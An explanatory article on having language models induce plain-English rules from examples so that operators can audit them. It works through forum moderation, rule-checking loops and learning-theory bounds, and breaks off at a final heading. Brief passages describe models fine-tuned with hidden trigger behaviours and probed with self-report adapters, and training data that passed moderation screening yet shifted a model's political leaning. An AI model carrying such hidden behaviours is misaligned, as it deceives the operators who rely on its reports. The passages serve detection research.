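# Inducing written rules from examples so that operators can audit them

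## What it means to write a rule from examples, and what can go wrong

Rule induction means working out a general rule from particular decided cases. Language models can now do it in plain English. Someone supplies examples of the decisions they want, and the model writes a sentence, or a short list of sentences, that accounts for them. This matters most to operators, the people and organizations that customize an AI system for their own use. It gives them a text to read, test and edit, where they would otherwise have only the examples and the model's behavior. The text's usefulness depends on whether it matches what the operator meant and whether the system follows it.

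Online moderation suits this kind of customization because communities have different norms. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) notes that the same expression can get different verdicts in different communities, and that models can now use a community's policies and examples when they are run, whereas earlier systems needed new training data.

### Eight posts and one sentence

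Suppose the moderators of a cycling forum want an AI system to take down bad posts. They have never written a policy, so they give it eight posts they have already ruled on.

| Post | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Dan, you're an idiot if you think that chain will last." | remove |
| "Nobody asked you, Priya, you clown." | remove |
| "Only a moron like Tom would buy that frame." | remove |
| "Marta, you are too stupid to own a bike." | remove |
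| "Dan, I think that chain will snap within a month." | keep |
| "That frame is rubbish." | keep |
| "Which tyres suit wet roads?" | keep |
| "Priya, thanks, that fixed it." | keep |

A language model reads these cases and writes: "Remove posts that insult another member." The sentence fits all eight.

The intended norm, the induced rule and the system's conduct can all differ. The intended norm is the standard that the moderators meant the cases to convey, whether or not anyone has written it down. The induced rule is the sentence the model wrote. The system's conduct is what happens to posts. If the moderators also wanted abuse of outsiders removed, the induced rule misstates the norm. If the system leaves up "Great advice as ever, Tom, from a man who has never finished a ride" because the model applying the rule does not count sarcasm as an insult, its conduct departs from the rule as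 the moderators read it. These two mismatches can also hide each other. A system might remove abuse of outsiders anyway because of its earlier training, so the moderation log looks right even though the rule is wrong.

Two models can apply the same written policy differently. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the full moderation policy for the social network Bluesky. The models mostly agreed, but Qwen often labeled posts safe that Gemma had labeled rude. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers judged these disputed posts independently, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. The text did not determine how the models applied it, and although it is useful to assume a single intended norm, there may not be one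 for borderline posts.

### What an operator can read

The quickest way to customize a model by example is to paste the cases into its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. The operator can read the cases and their verdicts but can't see what the model infers from them. This can still work well. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on a random sample of Bluesky posts using F1, a score that combines the share of flagged posts that were violations with the share of violations that were flagged. Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the detailed written policy and 0.59 with past decisions instead (ten for each type of violation, plus ten harmless posts). People wrote that policy, so the result doesn't test induced rules, but it does suggest that the case for a written rule can't rest on accuracy alone, at least for the strongest models. The Qwen models did worse with examples than with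 the policy, and the examples made Gemini about 2.7 times as expensive to run.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it on the cases. The operator can still read the training set, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with free-market answers in dry academic prose. They checked the answers by hand, kept out parties and politicians, and got the data past OpenAI's moderation screening. The model moved rightward on criminal justice and the environment, which the training data did not cover. Fine-tuning another copy on fifty examples of workplace HR guidance moved it leftward, by about 90% as much as a full set of left-leaning economics answers did. A smaller open model, Gemma-3 12B, moved in the same directions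 but much less.

The same researchers also put five of the training examples into the prompt of the original model. This recovered most of the shift on economics, but usually far less on other topics. Some of the gap may come from the amount of data, since the prompt had five examples and the training set had 200. Still, an operator who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred tidy cases has not audited it by rereading them.

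The remaining option is to have a model write a rule from the cases, so that the operator can read the rule. This suits people who know a bad post when they see one but can't define it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build personal filters for YouTube comments by labeling examples, by writing rules and by prompting a language model. Participants found labeling easiest when their preferences were intuitive but ill-defined. However, labeling leaves the user the least to inspect, while rules that classify text directly are the most transparent. A rule induced from labels could combine the ease of labeling with the readability of rules. But labels carry less information than the people who give them tend to assume. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues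 (2026) note that a judgment about which of two answers is better records a choice but not the reasons for it. The forum's eight verdicts also leave out the reasons.

### A rule that runs and a rule that describes

An induced rule can play either of two roles in a system, and the difference decides what an error in it costs.

In the executed design, the rule replaces the examples. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a strict version. A language model writes text-matching patterns from labeled examples, software tests them on held-out examples, and from then on only the patterns run. The finished system for marking personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights consisted of 22 patterns, so anyone who can read them can see everything the system will do.

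A model, called the annotator, has to read a rule such as "Remove posts that insult another member" and judge whether a given post falls under it. An executor (a program, a vote count or another language model) then turns such judgments into a final decision. The executor matters a good deal when there are several rules, because a list of principles leaves open which one wins when two conflict. Clifford and colleagues call such a list "not yet an executable decision rule". An executed rule in plain English therefore affects the system's decisions only through a reader's interpretation, and the dispute over rudeness on Bluesky shows how much two readers can differ.

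In the descriptive design, a model learns directly from the examples, and the written rule is a report on what it learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, worked on models that had been fine-tuned to have a hidden behavior, such as answering in French whenever an odd marker appears in the prompt. For each model, they trained a small add-on that makes it describe its own behavior in English. The method picked up all seven behaviors they tested. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, missed some of them, and where it got no signal, more than 95% of its reports named a wrong behavior. The new add-on roughly halved the rate of these false reports, but many remained. The scoring was also lenient about conditions, which make up most of the content of a moderation rule. For the French model, the target was only the switch into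 French, so a report could count as correct without mentioning the marker that triggers it.

The two designs respond differently when someone edits the text. If the forum runs an executed rule and a moderator changes "another member" to "anyone", different posts should come down the next day. In the descriptive design, the same edit changes only the document, and the model behaves as before until somebody retrains it.

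### What auditing involves

To audit an induced rule, an operator has to understand it, predict decisions from it, find its errors and correct them. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next.

Understanding means being able to say what the rule covers, including the awkward words. Does "member" include someone who left last year?

Prediction has an established test, which *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls forward simulation. A person gets an explanation and an input, and must say what the model will output. In the paper's counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one. More recent work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses "counterfactual simulation" to mean predicting the model's behavior on an altered input.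 In the forum, that would mean predicting what happens to the first post if "Dan" becomes "the mechanic". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and model judges on questions of this type. All these tests score the prediction against what the model does, whether or not the model is right, so a moderator could get full marks without noticing that the rule is wrong.

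Finding errors in a rule requires knowing the norm, which the rule doesn't contain. For example, one of Kovács and colleagues' patterns, meant to catch quantities, also caught case numbers such as 1432/03. It looked perfect on the examples held back for checking, where it matched only twice, both times correctly, but its F1 on the test documents was 5.7 out of 100. The researchers found the fault by reading the pattern and corrected it with one sentence of feedback telling the model never to match numbers of that shape. The score rose to 35.6 after a repair round that took 92 seconds and also covered two other patterns. The result is encouraging, but the people reading the patterns were the system's own designers. The score for one type of information they had not touched also fell by 2.7 points, which may be noise, since repeated runs varied by about three points.

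*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts, gives an example closer to ordinary English. One of its questions was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", and that phrase added a timing condition nobody had intended. Reviewers can correct such wording without retraining a model. The rules there came from written policy, not from examples, but an induced rule can easily contain the same kind of mistake, in which a few plausible extra words change which cases count.

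### Five ways a rule can relate to the norm

A misstatement is a difference in content between the induced rule and the intended norm. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations between a guessed rule and a true one, following an analysis by the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987). To apply these relations to the forum, we keep the induced rule fixed at "Remove posts that insult another member" and vary the norm the moderators had in mind.

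| The rule is | Posts the moderators meant to remove | A post that exposes the difference | Norm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical to the norm | insults to another member | none exists | | |
| too narrow | insults to anyone, member or not | "The mechanic on Mill Road is a cretin." | remove | keep |
| too broad | insults to another member, except banter between friends | "Tom, you muppet, see you Sunday as usual!" | keep | remove |
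| partly overlapping | hostility to another member, insulting or not | "Marta, post here again and I'll come to your house." | remove | keep |
| disjoint from the norm | adverts and notices that mention no other member | "Bike for sale, £200, collection only." | remove | keep |

In the partly overlapping case, the rule and the norm also differ in the opposite direction, because the rule removes the joke about Tom, which the norm keeps.

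Every norm in the table except the disjoint one gives exactly the eight verdicts that the moderators supplied, so checking the rule against those verdicts can't distinguish between these norms. If a rule agrees with even one correct "remove" verdict, that post falls under both the rule and the norm, so the two can't be disjoint. A disjoint rule therefore either disagrees with verdicts in its examples or came from examples with no correct "remove" verdicts.

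The relation between the rule and the norm also determines which test will reveal the error. If the rule is too broad, moderators who review the posts it removes will eventually find one that should have stayed up, such as the joke about Tom. If the rule is too narrow, reviewing removed posts won't reveal the error, because all of them deserve removal. Moderators then need a negative test, which is a post that the current rule excludes, such as the one about the mechanic. Most negative tests still reveal nothing because, like the question about wet-weather tyres, they fall outside the norm as well as the rule.

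### Wrong how often, out of what?

An error rate for induced rules means little without a denominator. Suppose the forum gets 10,000 posts a month, of which 300 insult members and 50 insult outsiders, and the moderators want both kinds removed. If the induced rule covers only insults to members, it gives the wrong verdict on the 50 posts that insult outsiders. The error rate is 0.5% if we count all posts, 14% if we count only the posts that should be removed, and 100% if we count rules, since the only rule is misstated.

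A task is one rule-finding problem with its own set of cases, and counting by task gives another figure. If a model writes five rules for each of 100 forums and misstates exactly one rule in each of 40 forums, then 8% of the rules are misstated, but 40% of the forums have a misstated rule.

Real studies show the same spread. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model classified objects and stated the rule it was using. Its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of rules, and 68.7% of its classifications over the last quarter of the objects were correct. On a subset that the researchers annotated, its stated rule agreed with its own classifications 95.5% of the time. One could therefore report a failure rate of 56%, 31% or under 5%, depending on the measure. The last figure measures only how often the stated rule disagreed with the model's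 classifications, not whether either matched the true rule.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles in which a few colored grids show a transformation, and asked for both the rule and the resulting grid. When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers, or roughly a fifth of all the puzzles, came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on a pattern the puzzle's designers had not intended. For people the share was about 7% of correct answers, though the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules, so the true figure may be higher. When the grids were images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. An operator who judged the rules by the answers would have overestimated how often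 o3 found the intended rule with text and underestimated it with images.

Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage as the share of all comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those comparisons that it gets right. A principle that applies to only two comparisons in a hundred can therefore be 100% accurate if it gets both right. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of all held-out verdicts that an executor reproduces from the whole list of principles, so it also counts the other 98 comparisons.

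## How a language model proposes a rule and checks it

The forum's moderators could ask a language model for a rule and use the first one it writes. Most research systems do more than that. They generate many candidate rules, try each one on the cases, and repair or drop those that give wrong verdicts. The usual loop has five steps:

1. The proposer reads the cases and writes several candidate rules. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the candidates differ.
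2. The system merges candidates that seem to mean the same thing.
3. A checker applies each remaining candidate to every case, and the system compares the results with the moderators' verdicts.
4. The system drops weak candidates and sends promising ones back to the proposer, along with the cases they got wrong.
5. When a candidate reproduces every verdict, or when the budget runs out, the system returns the best rule it has.

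### The loop on eight posts

Suppose the proposer writes six candidate rules for the forum. Two of them, "Remove posts that insult another member" and "Delete posts that are rude about a fellow member", look like the same rule, so the system drops the second and checks the other five.

| Candidate | Verdicts reproduced | Posts it gets wrong | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove posts that name another member. | 6 of 8 | removes the warning about Dan's chain and the thanks to Priya | drop |
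| Remove posts that express a negative opinion. | 6 of 8 | removes the warning about Dan's chain and "That frame is rubbish." | drop |
| Remove posts that contain "idiot", "clown" or "moron". | 7 of 8 | keeps "Marta, you are too stupid to own a bike." | revise |
| Remove posts that insult another member. | 8 of 8 | none | keep |
| Remove posts that insult anyone. | 8 of 8 | none | keep |

The proposer repairs the word list by adding "stupid", and the list then also scores eight out of eight. Three rules now fit every case, so they tie on score. If the system returns whichever rule passed first, the moderators' policy depends on the order in which the proposer wrote its candidates. The word list is clearly the worst of the three, because it would remove "That was a stupid hill, Marta, but well ridden" and leave up "Marta, you cretin."

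The merge in step 2 was also a decision, because it discarded a slightly different rule without testing it. "Nobody asked you, Priya" shows the difference, since it is rude but arguably not an insult.

### Hypothesis Search

To check an English rule automatically, something has to apply it to the cases, and in 2023 language models did this badly. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, got around the problem by having GPT-4 translate its rules into the programming language Python, so that a computer could run them. Their hardest test was ARC, a collection of puzzles about transforming colored grids. For each puzzle, the procedure was as follows:

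1. GPT-4 reads the examples and writes 64 hypotheses, which are candidate rules in English.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 into eight. In another version, a person picks a correct one, if there is one.
3. GPT-4 writes eight programs for each hypothesis that remains.
4. The computer runs the programs on the examples. A program p passes if p(x) = y for every example with input x and output y, and the search for that hypothesis stops at the first program that passes.
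5. If no program passes, GPT-4 revises each one. It sees the error message if the program crashed. Otherwise it sees an example that came out wrong, with the expected and actual outputs.
6. After at most three rounds of revision, the system falls back on the program that got the most examples right.

The revisions change the program but not the English hypothesis. The hypothesis stays in GPT-4's prompt, but the test in step 4 compares the program only with the examples, so a revised program can pass even if it no longer implements the hypothesis. An operator who audits the hypothesis would then be checking a rule that the program doesn't follow.

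On 100 ARC puzzles, GPT-4 solved 17 by answering directly, 23 by writing programs without hypotheses, and 30 with the full procedure. It solved 33 when a person picked the hypothesis and 45 when people wrote it. On List Functions, a set of tasks about transforming lists of numbers, direct answers scored 31%, programs alone 59% and the full procedure 69%. Written hypotheses helped little without code. GPT-4 solved 19% of the ARC puzzles when it went straight from a hypothesis to the answer, even when people had written the hypothesis.

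These scores are now out of date, but the design is still in use. Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, ran the same kind of loop on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, and scored 60.6% with GPT-5.5 and 62.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a single attempt.

### Iterative hypothesis refinement

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) revises the rule itself instead of only the program. GPT-4 proposes five rules. The system scores each rule by the fraction of examples whose output it reproduces and selects the highest scorer. It then gives GPT-4 the examples that rule got wrong, and GPT-4 writes new candidates. This loop runs for at most three rounds.

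Software checked the rules. For some tasks GPT-4 wrote them in a fixed format that a simple function or a grammar parser could apply directly, and for others it first translated English rules into Python. The researchers then had GPT-4 itself apply the finished rules to new cases. The table compares the results when software applied the rules, when GPT-4 applied them, and when GPT-4 answered directly from the examples without writing a rule.

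| Task | New cases right: direct answers | Rules applied by software | Rules applied by GPT-4 | Tasks with every new case right: direct answers | Rules applied by software | Rules applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a light | 64.0% | 82.5% | 77.8% | 28.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Translating invented words into colors | 61.7% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
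| Transforming lists of numbers | 65.1% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 39.6% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Transforming small grids | 33.1% | 18.7% | 10.8% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 wrote good rules for the first three tasks but applied them less reliably than software did. Much of the fall from 85% to zero on the translation task comes from the measure, which counts a task as solved only if all ten of its new cases are right. If GPT-4 gets 67.6% of cases right and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 2% of the time. The fall in per-case accuracy, from 93.3% to 67.6%, is a fairer comparison and is still large. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not close the gap.

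Proposing more candidate rules did not always help. On the translation task, the loop scored 98.2% with one candidate per round and 93.3% with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing rules only by how well they fit the examples may have favored rules that generalized less well.

### Can newer models apply their own rules?

Language models can mostly follow short, explicit rules, but on the problems in *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), inferring a rule from examples was harder than following a stated one. *MatheMagic* changed the rules of arithmetic, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply" or every result might go up by five. Models received either a statement of the new rule or only examples of it. GPT-5 scored 83.7% from the rule alone and 73.7% from eight examples, and it needed 64 examples to do as well as it did from the rule. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4%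 from the rule and 47.3% from 512 examples.

The same researchers had another model turn the explanations for wrong answers into code. For GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B, the code reproduced the model's answer in 92–99% of cases, so the answers usually followed from the stated explanations. However, many explanations contained no clear rule and amounted to a guess by analogy with a nearby example, which weakens this evidence.

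Models still make mistakes when several rules interact. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports a failure in an invented world where a fox that enters a garden starves, a starving fox loses three objects, and each lost object makes it lose two of another kind. The model had all the rules but applied only the one that sets the fox's starting stock of the second kind at seven, so it answered 7 instead of 1. A model could make the same mistake with a moderation policy whose exceptions have their own exceptions.

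Rules about language are also hard to pass from one model call to another. Zhu used 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out a language's grammar from a few translations. GPT-5.5 solved 58.3% by answering directly. When it had to write and refine a rule, and a separate call applied the written rule, it solved 25.0%. A more careful version of this procedure raised the score to 46.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding scores were 64.6%, 32.6% and 63.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the written rules were incomplete or the separate call misapplied them, but either would be a problem for an operator who relies on the text.

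Models that state a rule well also tend to act on it well. Across 48 combinations of model and task in text-based games, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played. For people, the correlation was 0.85.

Language models are good at proposing rules, but they can miss unusual ones. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on chess, card and dice games with hidden special rules. Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, and models trained to reason at length scored below 25%. Those models are old now, but the result is a reason to test an induced rule on unusual cases, where a community's norm is most likely to differ from the obvious one.

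### Code, models and people as checkers

The loop is only as good as its checker, and each kind of checker can verify something different.

| Checker | What it can verify | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Executed code | exactly which verdict the program gives on each case | the program may not match the English rule, and terms such as "insult" have no good translation into code |
| A language model applying the rule | whether a rule in ordinary words reproduces the verdicts | it may skip part of the rule, misread it or fall back on a word's usual meaning |
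| A person | whether the rule matches what the operator meant | people disagree with one another and can review only a few cases |

Code works well for rules about the form of a text. The forum's word list can be written as a one-line program, but no list of words captures "insult another member". Kovács and colleagues found that the text-matching patterns RuleChef writes for court decisions beat direct prompting of the same language model on dates, quantities and reference numbers. The patterns did worse on names, places and organizations, which depend more on meaning.

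A language model can check either kind of rule, but it may reject a good rule and trigger a needless repair, or accept a bad one. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 judging and correcting its own work without outside software. On the translation task, it got 46.3% of new cases right, compared with 93.3% when the loop used a parser.

A model that checks a rule uses the rule's wording to some degree. Mamaev and Vergani (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of concepts such as hate speech. For all six concepts, swapping one definition for another changed more labels on average than paraphrasing a definition did. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reassigned the definitions in three sets of instructions for labeling political texts, so that familiar labels no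 longer had their original meanings. The models, however, rarely treated the new definitions as authoritative, and fine-tuning reinforced the old meanings. If the forum's rule gave "insult" a special sense, a model might keep using the ordinary one and report that the rule had failed.

Only people can compare a rule with an unwritten intention, and the choice of people matters. Qiu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare rules written by GPT-4 with rules written by other people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the workers was 0.53 on which rule fitted the examples better and only 0.13 on which was clearer. These workers had no stake in the rules. Moderators judging their own policy might agree more, though the disputed Bluesky posts give little reason to expect that.

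People can also ask why a rule and a verdict disagree, which an automatic loop doesn't do. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this with codebooks, the written instructions that social scientists give to people or models who label texts. A reviewer reads five to ten of the affected documents and decides whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the rule is badly worded, the verdict is doubtful, or the case needs a policy decision that nobody has made. The rule is rewritten only if it is badly worded.

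People wrote the codebooks in that study, but an induced rule could easily have the same faults. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, while a clarification allowed the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds. Tai and Li fixed this clause and the vague entry for "Other", and F1 for "Other" on held-out reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They also found that near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, but they left that rule unchanged. A loop that rewards agreement with every verdict would have kept revising the rule to separate those reports, and might have added a distinction that didn't exist.

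A repair can also help one model and hurt another. For a codebook on how politicians claim credit after European summits, a rewrite based on the errors of Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 on the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered that of Meta's Llama by 0.029. An operator who changes the model that applies the rule therefore needs to run the check again, even if the rule's wording hasn't changed.

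### Repairs that memorize

The forum's word list passed because the proposer added an exception for the one post it had missed. Real systems also add exceptions. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 begin with a rule that removed the number 2 from a list, and then revise it to remove 6 if the list contained a 6 and otherwise 2. GPT-4 tended to make small changes like this instead of starting again, so it often failed to fix a bad first guess. Some systems explicitly prompt the model for exceptions. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses one prompt for errors that the current rules fail to cover and another for rules that are too broad. The prompt for broad rules includes an instruction to keep the original pattern and add exceptions and examples.

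Zhu tried to prevent this by splitting the work into separate model calls. Some calls write the rule, another turns it into code, and another revises the rule and has the code rewritten from scratch. With GPT-5.5, this method scored 60.6% on ARC-AGI-2, against 51.9% for ordinary refinement, but it processed about three times as much text. The first proposal mattered a great deal, since the score fell to 40.1% when a weaker model handled the early stages.

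The improvement seems to come from keeping the stages separate rather than from the written rule. In a further test, the revising call received only the code, not the rule, yet GPT-5.5 still scored 58.1%, and Gemini's score rose from 62.4% to 72.8%. Better results from a loop that writes rules are therefore poor evidence that the written rule shapes the code.

### RuleChef

RuleChef's final product is a set of rules. A language model writes a first set of patterns, then software runs them and groups the failures by type: missed items, false hits, and hits in the wrong category. The model, which has access only to training cases, receives a sample from each group and writes patches. To guard against patches that memorize those cases, the software accepts a patch only if, on held-out cases, F1 does not fall or precision (the share of hits that are correct) improves.

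This acceptance test made a large difference. For dates, quantities and reference numbers, Kovács and colleagues report an F1 of 74.2 out of 100 when the model wrote its patterns in one go. Repair without the test lowered the score to 63.2, while repair with it raised the score to 83.5. For names, places and other items that depend on meaning, the corresponding scores were 7.4, 38.2 and 44.4. These were single runs, but most of the differences are much larger than the usual variation between runs. In a longer version, a further model directs the repairs and merges redundant patterns. It ended after eight rounds with nine patterns and scores of 81.7 and 47.8. An auditor would therefore have nine patterns to read instead of 36, and they do about as well.

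When two patterns conflict, the one with higher priority wins, and RuleChef breaks ties by precision on the held-out cases. To reduce the risk of trusting a pattern that was right only by chance, it measures precision with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a rate that adjusts for small samples. At the usual 95% level, a pattern that was right twice out of twice counts as about 34% precise, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 counts as about 89%.

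Operators give up some coverage when they use patterns that anyone can inspect. On 127 full court decisions, RuleChef's patterns found 71.9% of the personal information, while a neural network fine-tuned for the task found 91.9%. On bank customers' questions, 126 patterns covered 62.5% of the queries, and 97.6% of the labels they assigned were correct. The language model that wrote the patterns got 98% right when it answered every query itself. Operators can use patterns like these for the easy cases and send the rest to a model or a person.

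RuleChef can also learn rules from another model's calls, without human verdicts. After observing 50 calls, it had 40 patterns, which covered about half of the queries with 96% precision. The operator gets a readable approximation of the other model's decisions, including its mistakes.

### Narrative Learning

Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, describes Narrative Learning, a method in which the model follows the same English instructions that a person would read. One model, the overseer, writes instructions for sorting cases into two classes. A cheaper model, the underling, applies them to one case at a time. The first instruction is to choose at random. After each round, the overseer receives the scores, along with some cases that the underling got right and some that it got wrong, and rewrites the instructions. Training stops after three rounds without improvement on separate validation cases.

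Three of the six test datasets were well known, so Baker disguised them. For example, Titanic passengers became patients in a medical study, which kept the models from using information from their training about who survived. The method beat seven established explainable methods on five of the six datasets. It scored 78.4% on the Titanic data, compared with 76.5% for the best of the other methods, and 89.4% on breast cancer data, compared with 85.2%.

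Something seems to be wrong with the baselines, though, so the margins are weak evidence of whether Narrative Learning is better than older methods. A dummy method that always predicts the more common class scored below 50% on five of these two-class datasets, which should rarely happen. Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes with a straight line, scored only 68% on an artificial dataset that had a straight-line boundary and no noise.

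The instructions are more informative because they vary widely in usability. OpenAI's o1 wrote four short rules for the Titanic data that anyone could apply by hand. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a long scheme with percentage weights and "quadratic scoring" but no formula. GPT-4o wrote that having zero or more relatives aboard often went with survival, a condition that every passenger meets. All three texts are in plain English, but a reader could predict the underling's verdicts only from o1's. Baker measured the variety of the vocabulary instead of testing human readers. The final classifier also takes a majority vote among three sets of instructions, so an auditor has to read all three and work out how they combine.

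### What passing the check establishes

A rule passes if it is consistent with the cases when the checker applies it, but no step in the loop compares the rule with what the operator meant.

In Hypothesis Search, Wang and colleagues found only one program that passed every example and then failed on the test grid, so passing the examples was nearly enough. But their puzzles have very detailed answers. Even a three-by-three grid with ten colors can be filled in a billion ways, so a wrong program is unlikely to produce the right grid by accident. The forum's eight yes-or-no verdicts can form only 256 patterns. If 64 candidate rules each gave verdicts by tossing a coin, there would be a 22% chance that at least one matched all eight. Real candidates are better than coin tosses, but a wrong rule is still much more likely to pass when the answers are yes-or-no verdicts than when they are grids.

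A model that has seen few examples can propose a rule that fits them but differs from the intended one. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien and colleagues tested GPT-5 on altered arithmetic. When it had seen one example, its score rose by 59 points if they accepted any answer backed by a rule that fitted the example, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind. The difference between the two scores almost vanished with 16 or more examples, but those examples were drawn at random from one exact rule, which is rarely true of a moderator's cases.

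The check also treats every verdict as correct. GPT-4 failed to find a program that fitted the examples for five of 89 text-editing tasks, and Wang and colleagues traced three of those failures to mistakes in the examples. A rule that fits the mistake is more worrying, because a failure at least draws attention to the bad example. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one example in eight, GPT-3.5's accuracy on new cases fell from 42.2% to 27.0%.

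Held-out cases reveal memorized repairs, but they come from the same source as the cases that produced the rule. Tai and Li therefore take a better held-out score to mean only that the new wording helps that particular annotator reproduce the existing labels, and the wording may still be wrong. Held-out cases can also miss rare kinds of post. In the forum with 10,000 posts a month, 50 insult outsiders. If the moderators test "Remove posts that insult another member" on 100 posts chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them insults an outsider, in which case the rule will pass without being tested on the cases it gets wrong.

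## Why a few examples fit many different rules

Suppose the forum gets only 20 kinds of post, and a policy is a decision to keep or remove each kind. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible policies. If the moderators rule on eight of the kinds, 4,096 policies still agree with every verdict. For each of the other 12 kinds, half of those policies remove it and half keep it, so a learner can't predict the moderators' ruling from the verdicts alone. To generalize, it has to exclude some policies in advance or treat some as more likely than others.

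### How many random cases are enough?

Start with a learner that considers only a fixed, finite list of rules. A standard result in learning theory, which Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, state and prove, gives a number of cases that is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

H is the list of candidate rules and |H| is how many there are. The number of random cases is m. The error rate that we want to exclude is ε, δ is the risk we accept that a rule with a higher error rate slips through, and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

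1. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases. The chance that it gets one random case right is less than 1 − ε.
2. The cases are independent, so the chance that it gets all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| such bad rules. The chance that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
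4. Require this to be no more than δ and solve for m.

With 1,000 candidate rules, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a maximum error rate of 5% (ε = 0.05), the formula gives 9.904/0.05, which rounds up to 199 cases. With ten cases, it excludes only rules that are wrong more than 99% of the time. Using (1 − ε)^m instead of the looser bound e^(−εm) lowers that threshold to 63%, which is still a higher error rate than tossing a coin.

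| Candidate rules | Error rate to exclude | Random cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 5% | 199 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.5% | 1,981 |
| 10^30 (every string of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000) | more than 5% | 1,442 |
| 1 (a finished rule, tested on fresh cases) | more than 5% | 60 |

The number of candidate rules matters less than one might expect, because only its logarithm enters the formula. But |H| has to count every rule the proposer might have written, not just the 64 or so it wrote after reading the cases. The last row is the most useful to an operator, since it shows that once the rule is fixed, 60 fresh random cases without a mistake are enough, however the rule was produced.

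A 5% error rate is also a poor standard for moderation. In the forum with 10,000 posts a month, the moderators want 350 removed, so a rule that removes nothing is wrong on only 3.5% of posts. The rule that overlooks insults to outsiders is wrong on 0.5%, and ruling out errors of that size takes about 2,000 cases.

All these figures assume that the training cases and the later test cases come independently from the same distribution, an assumption stated in the *COS 511* notes (Schapire and Xi, 2008). Eight posts that the moderators happened to remember don't meet that condition.

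### What prior beliefs add

The bound protects against the worst case, because it holds whichever rule on the list is right. A Bayesian would reply that nobody learns like that. People think some rules are far more plausible than others before they see any cases, and so does any useful learner. Bayes' rule combines that plausibility with the evidence:

probability of a rule given the cases ∝ prior probability of the rule × probability of the cases given the rule

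Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and each wrong one agrees with the moderators on about half of all cases. After eight verdicts, about four wrong rules would still fit. A learner that started with all 1,000 equally likely would give the right rule a probability of about 20%. If it had started by giving the right rule a 10% chance, that probability would be about 97%, so sensible starting expectations can replace a large number of cases.

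These expectations can also mislead the learner. If the forum's norm is odd enough that the learner initially gave it one chance in 10,000, the same eight verdicts raise its probability to only about 2.5%, and the learner will probably choose a more ordinary rule. Language models get their expectations from what people usually write, so this is a concern for communities with unusual norms.

The assumption that wrong rules fail half the time is also optimistic. "Remove posts that insult another member" and "Remove posts that insult anyone" agree on 99.5% of the forum's posts and on all eight examples. The examples should therefore not change the learner's preference between the two rules, unless the choice of examples is itself evidence.

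### The size principle

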